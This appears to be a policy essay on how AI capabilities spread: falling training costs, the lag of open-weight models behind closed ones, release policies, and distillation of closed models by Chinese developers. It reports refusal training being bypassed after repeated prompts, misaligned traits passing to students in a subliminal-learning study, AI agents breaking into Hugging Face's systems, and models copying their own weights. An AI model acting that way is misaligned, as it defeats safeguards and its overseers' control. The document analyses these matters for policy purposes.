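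*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates, by a different method, that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year. It puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share the same training methods. On average, their capability rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, capability also rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what increased compute explained. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives the yearly factor, exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

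That result depends heavily on three families of models. Taken alone, two imply fourfold and fivefold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, a difference the paper could not explain. The paper gives a range of 1 to 50 times a year.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI's analyst found the models that had reached that level with the least training compute up to that time. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's confidence in each level gives about 60-fold.

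The slopes range from about 2 times a year at one capability level to about 30,000 times at another. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said this suggested the method was unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use, because they do more calculation for each answer. The analyst agreed that training on test-like material was an important limitation, but questioned whether reasoning training was one, comparing it to earlier advances that count as algorithmic progress. He expected a fall of 20 times over the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critic also thought that 3 times a year was too low, and his forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a fall of about 13 times.

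The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. Unlike the leader, a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models that had learned from stronger ones in this way, because they wanted to measure how much the algorithms had improved. Catch-up matters more for estimating the number of future builders, so 3 is probably too low even if 60 is too high.

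Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At a factor of 10, an actor with a thousandth of the compute it needs would wait three years, compared with ten years at a factor of 2 and 1.8 years at a factor of 50. The essay attributes much of the progress to better training data rather than better algorithms, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower range, 2 to 6, from an earlier study, published in 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see its internal results, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

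### Why small projects may gain less

All these calculations use the same g for everyone, but it may be lower for people with little compute, because some of the best improvements work well only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at 10^16 FLOP, a very small run, ten years of better algorithms may have cut the required compute by a factor of only 20. That is a factor of about 1.35 a year, and at that rate a thousandfold reduction would take 23 years.

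*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests of several algorithmic improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only in large runs. Josephson concludes that developers with a lot of compute also have an advantage in research, because they can test methods that look useless in small runs.

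This is little comfort to an enforcer, because a run of 10^16 FLOP is a billion times smaller than GPT-4's, and nobody expects a run that small to produce a dangerous general-purpose model. For runs of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI uses the same study to estimate a gain of 2.23 times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 8.6 years. The estimate leaves out gains from better data and post-training, and it extends the trend 100,000 times beyond the study's largest experiments, which used 10^18 FLOP. If the pattern holds at larger scales, the smallest actors will wait longer than the table suggests, because g will shrink as the required run gets smaller.

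### The price of using a model

The price companies charge for using a model also falls quickly, and is easy to confuse with the cost of training one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 each year, the slowest of the available estimates. Part of any such fall may come from competition between sellers, which doesn't make training cheaper.

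A lower price gives more people access to a capability without making them builders. The company that sells access still runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse requests and close accounts, and a government can order it to stop. Cheaper use matters more for preemption once an actor has a copy of the weights, because running the model is then the only computing left to pay for.

### Whether the largest spenders stay ahead

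Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep their lead even as older capabilities spread, because the improvements that let a small company match last year's best model also let the leaders build a better one. The leaders are also spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

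After DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, Epoch AI argued in an essay that AI companies would buy more chips, although many commentators expected them to buy fewer. It reasoned that DeepSeek's methods should also work in the largest training runs, which makes those runs more worthwhile. Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. Epoch AI acknowledged that the trend could reverse if extra capability stopped being worth paying for. Computers' share of the American economy, for example, grew until about 2000 and then shrank.

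Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, reach the opposite conclusion about the lead. They call a model with a small fixed training budget "meek", and argue that meek models will end up nearly as good as the best. Their starting point is a scaling law for loss:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, and 1.7 is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can lower. Halving the loss above that floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

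The paper then compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The leader pulls ahead at first, but as both approach the floor, its extra money buys less and less, and the gap closes.

With these numbers, the gap is widest about 3.3 years after the start. It then closes slowly and is still 44 per cent of its peak after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. Under an older scaling law, with an exponent of 0.057, the gap would peak at about ten years.

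The meek developer can fall further behind in time even as the gap in loss narrows. In the same example, its effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra calculations, grows 3.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold. After ten years the meek developer has the effective compute the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. After twenty years it is 9.6 years behind. Its loss is close to the leader's because the leader's recent spending has done so little to lower loss.

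The MIT argument and the claim that leaders stay ahead therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a dangerous capability appears at a certain loss, an enforcer needs to know how many years after the leader everyone else will reach that loss. Fast growth in the leader's spending lengthens this gap for anyone on a fixed budget, and more so for capabilities that appear later. Many followers will raise their budgets too, which shortens the gap.

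### What would show either side wrong

The evidence for the meek-models argument is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The gap between their scores on a test of academic knowledge shrank quickly. But those prices are for using the models, and the cheap ones may have been expensive to train. For training, they had to use model size as a rough substitute for compute. By that measure the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

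Their model predicts that the gap between the leading AI systems and those with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, should peak around 2027, because systems of that size were among the best around 2023. If the gap keeps widening for years after 2027, either the model or the values used in it are wrong. They doubt that the model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such systems are not limited to imitating human text. Frontier developers now rely heavily on both methods.

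The argument also depends on improvements reaching everyone. A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), points out that secrecy could greatly slow the small developers. They would still catch up as long as some progress is shared, but that could take a very long time.

The case for a lasting lead depends on revenue, because the leaders can keep multiplying their spending only while investors expect revenue to grow with it. If revenue stalled, the gap in compute would stop growing and might shrink. The lead would also lose its value if performance on the tasks people care about turned out to have a ceiling, as it does in spell-checking, where a model can't do better than correcting every error.

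Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of performance measure can determine whether a developer with a fixed budget catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. They prove that the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure with no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

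If a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that makes an error with probability ε at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails one step in 100, and about 690 for a model that fails one in 1,000. On a test of single steps, the two models would get similar scores of 99 and 99.9 per cent, even though the second can do tasks ten times as long.

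In chess, for example, a program running on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so additional strength helps win games only against other programs.

### Danger at a fixed level and danger from a lead

Some dangers begin when a model reaches a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of a model that can reliably guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon, or help a user reproduce a software vulnerability. Once a model can do this, it hardly matters that a better one exists elsewhere. The formula for the wait applies directly to these dangers, and the number of potential builders keeps growing. Restrictions on chip sales can delay a builder, but it will still reach the dangerous level as long as the chips and algorithms available to it keep improving.

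Other dangers depend on being ahead. A state that wants to dominate its rivals, for example, needs better AI than they have. Falling costs need not add many builders who pose this kind of danger, because each improvement that helps a small actor also raises the level it has to beat. The few largest spenders may remain the only ones able to build such AI for as long as they outspend everyone else.

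Defence can make the capability needed to do harm rise as the best models improve, instead of staying fixed. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their best models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. An attacker would then need a model close to the frontier. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with the help of a somewhat weaker one.

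A misaligned system could belong in either group. Yudkowsky treats the danger as fixed. In Tyre's more hopeful scenario, many aligned systems hold off a hostile one, and the danger depends on how far ahead the hostile system is. Someone who accepts this scenario can worry less about the thirtieth builder than about the first, but on Yudkowsky's view every builder has to be stopped, including any who come after the thirtieth.

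Preemption is difficult in both cases. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, an enforcer faces more and more small projects, each easier to attack than a frontier laboratory but harder to find. If the danger comes from having a lead over rivals, the targets stay few and conspicuous, but they belong to the richest companies and the most powerful states, including nuclear-armed ones.

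When a dangerous capability first appears, only the largest spenders have it, so a government cannot tell from the number of projects how many it will face later. If there are three at first, there may still be three in five years, or there may be hundreds. To know which, the government has to judge whether someone with an outdated model could still do the harm.

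## Open-weight releases and why they cannot be recalled

An actor with a small budget has to wait years only if it must train the model itself. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's weights, and anyone with the hardware to run the model can get it the same day without paying for the training. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website or an API (a connection for other programs).

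### What changes at release

Before a release, the developer controls every copy of the weights, so a government can take them all by seizing the developer's computers and backups. After the release, people download the file, pass it on and store it on machines with no internet connection, and nobody has a list of who they are. Closing or bombing the developer at that point prevents only its next model.

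*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose the model's users or withdraw the model.

Deleting every copy of the weights after a release is close to hopeless. If 1,000 people hold the weights and an enforcer has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding and deleting each person's copy, the chance of deleting them all is only 37 per cent. Anyone who still has a copy can then make more.

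A government cannot recall weights once they are released, but it can still order websites to take the file down, which will deter casual users, and it can prosecute people who do harm with the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can also help, but only at the right chokepoints.

Coercion therefore stops being useful once an open-weight model is released, which may be long before anyone uses it to do harm. One response to Tyre's essay was that enforcers could wait until a new system shows whether it is hostile. That might work for a system on its developer's computers, but by the time an open-weight model has done something terrible, enforcers no longer have a single place to intervene.

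Governments are not yet set up to act that early. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and AISI published its test results the following month. AISI also planned to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once Moonshot had released the weights. If either model had been intolerably dangerous, the discovery would have come too late. An enforcer would have to test such models before release, and if the developer is foreign, that requires either its cooperation or espionage. Even those tests could underestimate the danger, because users often make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to better software.

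The permanence of an open-weight release matters most for dangers that begin once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide a novice towards a biological weapon will still be able to do so in ten years, when many more people have the hardware to run it.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A person with the weights can run the model privately, as often as their hardware allows. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data to change its behaviour or improve it at a particular task. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training.

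The same access lets people remove safeguards. The developer can no longer screen requests or ban users, so the remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Its testers did not need to reverse it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts. Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with hacking tasks without any resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

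*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) examines how open-weight models affect efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safety rules or verify the user's purpose. The paper concludes that governments can no longer rely on an approach modelled on nuclear inspections.

Criminals already use open-weight models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This is ordinary crime, far from catastrophe, but closing DeepSeek would not have taken the model away from the hackers.

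### The hardware for a trillion parameters

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. To run it at full speed, a user has to fit all of them in the memory of their GPUs. The memory in gigabytes (GB) is

memory = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers usually train models with 16 bits for each parameter, but can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, and companies usually sell H100s in servers of eight.

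| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights (GB) | H100s needed to hold them | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 | 7 | 1 |

At 4 bits the model fits on one server, with up to 140 GB left for the text it is processing and for any parts that need higher precision. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts. Epoch AI's satellite survey may miss even a 100 MW data centre, which draws ten thousand times as much.

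A patient user may not need AI chips. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters to produce each token, and these take up 16 GB when stored at 4 bits each. An ordinary server with enough memory to hold the model, able to read about 400 GB a second, could therefore produce at most 25 tokens a second. That is slow for a business but fast enough for one person, and controls on AI chips would not prevent this use.

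Smaller models need even less. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year.

Training a new model is still impractical for the owner of one server. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If each H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a typical rate in large training runs, the server that can run the model would need about 57 years to train it. Seizing data centres can therefore still prevent most holders of the weights from building a better model.

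Running a model at very large scale is also expensive. Ten thousand of these servers would contain 80,000 H100s and draw about 100 MW, so an actor who wanted them all in one place would again need a large building that others could find. An enforcer therefore needs to know how many copies the harm requires. One server in a basement is enough if the danger is expert advice on making a weapon, but large data centres remain the right target if the danger is an AI workforce that outproduces a rival state's.

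### How far open models trail

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. An enforcer can use the catch-up lag, the time a frontier capability takes to appear in an open-weight model, to estimate how much warning to expect.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won at least 5 per cent of the comparisons.

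That rule is generous to open models. If an open model had to outscore the closed one to count as caught up, the average lag would be six months. The average gap in scores, 8 points, also suggests a longer lag. It is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch gives two other reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than Epoch can measure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that private testers often rent open models from outside companies, and their tests will exaggerate the gap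 if those companies run the models badly.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter estimate of the lag, using a different index of general capability. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on that index, but it scored 51 when the best closed model at the time scored 60.

AISI measured hacking ability alone. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. In similar tests during 2025, open models had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

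AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on their own in a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, and that model was not the best of its time. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore slightly understates how far V4-Pro lags.

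The simulated networks have no defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also says that its results cover only hacking and should not be used to infer other abilities. An open model that is four months behind in hacking could be much further behind in biology, or level with the frontier.

| Measurement | Open model | Published | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
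| General capability, Epoch AI | Best available each day | May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General capability, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 5 |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | Best available | September 2026 | About 7 |
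| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it had shrunk since 2025, whereas Epoch's estimate of four months is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025. The longer lags from the autumn of 2026 come from different tests, so they aren't evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

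In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, but they came too late for its comparison. AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but, as The Decoder reports, was still well behind the leading American models.

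The lag is measured from the closed model's public release, but the developer may have had the model for months by then. An enforcer who could see inside the leading laboratories would therefore have more warning time than the measured lag.

### Who releases the weights, and why

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. American companies have also released open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google's Gemma 4 in April 2026, but they keep their best models closed.

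Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and how open weights soon became central to Chinese AI. This is a small example of the problem for enforcement, since Meta had no power to stop other companies from building on Llama once they had it.

Developers attract users by releasing their models' weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives on why American companies use Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across the whole economy could be higher or lower, because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical and its records omit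 companies that run models on their own machines.

Price is a large part of the appeal. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies also want models they can adapt. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. The committees suspect a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, but ordinary competition for customers would explain much of this behaviour.

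These companies can also build strong models without the largest budgets. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, though this ratio is rough because Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Better algorithms probably explain part of the difference in compute, and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) may explain some of the rest.

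### Moves to restrict releases

By late 2026, some of the companies that had done most to spread frontier-class weights were becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. Z.ai reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

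These steps followed signals from the Chinese government. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". If China adopts the draft and applies it to published weights, it could slow the spread of dangerous models more than any American law, because so many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but it would not affect models already released.

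In December 2026 DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its model weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones separately in each area. It can release a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, but one that equals or beats the strongest needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. For a model at the global frontier, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin before publishing the weights.

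DeepSeek will test models without the protections of its online service, because people who download the weights won't have them. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that approval to offer a model online is not approval to release its weights. DeepSeek's policy does not name any model to withhold.

A single company can reasonably decide whether to release a model by comparing it with existing open ones, since withholding what people can already get elsewhere achieves little. But if every developer followed this rule, the least cautious one would set the standard, because each time it released a stronger model, the others could release anything weaker with few checks. The rule therefore limits the harm that one company adds but doesn't limit what becomes available.

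The US government has done less about open weights. The White House has a voluntary scheme to review the hacking abilities of some closed frontier models, but it leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The congressional committees want tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but they also want a larger US open-weight industry, which would reduce dependence on China and lead to more open releases.

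Any American ban would meet resistance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech regardless. The government might therefore have to win in court before it could stop a release by force, possibly in the few weeks between the end of training and publication.

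### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open weights point to benefits that closed models cannot fully provide. Users can keep their data private, and no supplier can change the model or take it away. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including part of AISI's own work.

Defenders can use the models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He gives the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

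Openness also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control everyone else's access to AI. This matters especially for preemption, because an enforcer who stops every rival project may end up with a monopoly. Published weights give some protection against that, since nobody can cut off the people who already have them. The protection is limited because a company with a hundred thousand servers can run far more copies of the same model than a university with one.

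Tyre's more hopeful scenario needs many defenders that are close to the frontier and independent of each other. Open release might supply the numbers, but a lag of a few months behind the frontier could be acceptable or fatal, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. A million copies of one model would also not be independent, because they share the same flaws and a trick that defeats one will probably defeat the rest.

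Most of the benefits of open weights don't require the most dangerous models to be open. A company that wants cheap, private software can use a model a year behind the frontier, and so can many researchers. But the argument about concentrated power applies most strongly to the best models. People who fear a monopoly more than misuse therefore have a reason to want even those released, although anyone who thinks a single misuse could kill millions has a stronger reason to oppose it.

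A compromise is to delay release while defenders use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI sees the present lag as useful for this purpose. But the fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A few months' delay therefore protects people only if the fixes reach their computers before someone with an open model works out which weaknesses they address.

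## Distillation, theft and models that copy themselves

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, may have learned some of its hacking from closed American models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. If so, American companies paid to develop abilities that Z.ai then copied by training on their models' answers, and anyone can now download the resulting model.

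Developers can gain a capability without repeating the original research by distilling it from an existing model or stealing that model's weights. A capable enough model might also copy its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. An enforcer who watches only the largest training runs could miss all three.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer writes many prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers and, if it can get them, the reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes while working through a problem. It discards the bad answers, sometimes using the teacher to identify them, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

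Most developers then add reinforcement learning. The student tries many problems, a program or another model grades its attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. The teacher can do the grading, which is useful when answers are hard to check. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has translated a whole program into another language without breaking it. Imitating the teacher first also makes reinforcement learning more productive, because a student that already solves more problems has more successes to learn from.

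A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, a probability of coming next, and then picks one. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities trains the student to match them by minimising the loss

L = −Σ_t Σ_v p(v | c_t) log q(v | c_t)

where c_t is the prompt plus the part of the answer before position t, v runs over the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The loss is lowest when p and q agree at every position. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made a version of this method famous in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which used it to fit the abilities of large models into smaller ones.

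Companies that sell access to closed models usually show customers only the text. The developer then knows which token y_t the teacher picked at each position, and the loss becomes

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | c_t)

If the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a student trained with the first loss learns all three numbers from a single query. With the second, it sees only one word per query, so it needs many answers to the same prompt to learn how likely the others were. The two losses are equal when averaged over many random answers, so hiding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

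Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can see its output probabilities. When a company distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, other developers can therefore distil the student more efficiently than the closed model, and without an account that someone could close.

### What a student picks up

In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a small version of Meta's Llama trained on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca's answers looked much like the OpenAI model's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) then tested how closely models trained on ChatGPT's answers matched ChatGPT itself. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and skill, however, these models closed little of the gap between ChatGPT and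 the base models they started from, except on tasks that their training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding examples.

Training on reasoning traces has since produced better results. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Qwen's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent.

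In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with learning without a teacher. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples from R1, and another with a long run of reinforcement learning. The distilled copy scored 72.6 per cent on the same competition, and the other scored 47 per cent.

These findings can be reconciled with the 2023 study. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the student must have gained most of its knowledge in pre-training and learned from the traces how to use it. A distiller therefore still needs a strong base model. It can pay for one itself or download one, as Muennighoff's team did.

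Competition problems have short answers that a computer can check, so they may be unusually easy to learn through distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because distillation passes on some skills more easily than others, or because Chinese companies use their limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

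A distiller chooses which examples to keep, so it can copy the teacher's skills without its refusals. Other traits can pass to the student without anyone choosing them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, and misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A company that distils a rival's model is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden aims this way, although it could still pick up any that show in the text.

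### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

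Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces reasoning traces in bulk. They also used Claude to grade other answers.

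CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's examples by orders of magnitude, but the three companies' shares were far from equal. The table divides Lambert's estimate among the companies in proportion to each one's number of exchanges.

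| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens (billions) | Multiple of R1's worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 | 19 to 51 |

Anthropic's figures therefore suggest that distillation contributed a lot at MiniMax, and probably at Moonshot, but only modestly at DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies. In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

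The data is cheap. At $15 per million tokens, about what Anthropic then charged for the output of its mid-priced model, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. But that data is a small part of what a new model needs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 times as many, and a company that wants its own base model still has to pay for a training run like that.

The US government took up the accusations in April. Defense One (2026) reported that a White House memo described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mostly in China, without naming any company. The memo also said that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

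In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They advise American companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful as training data.

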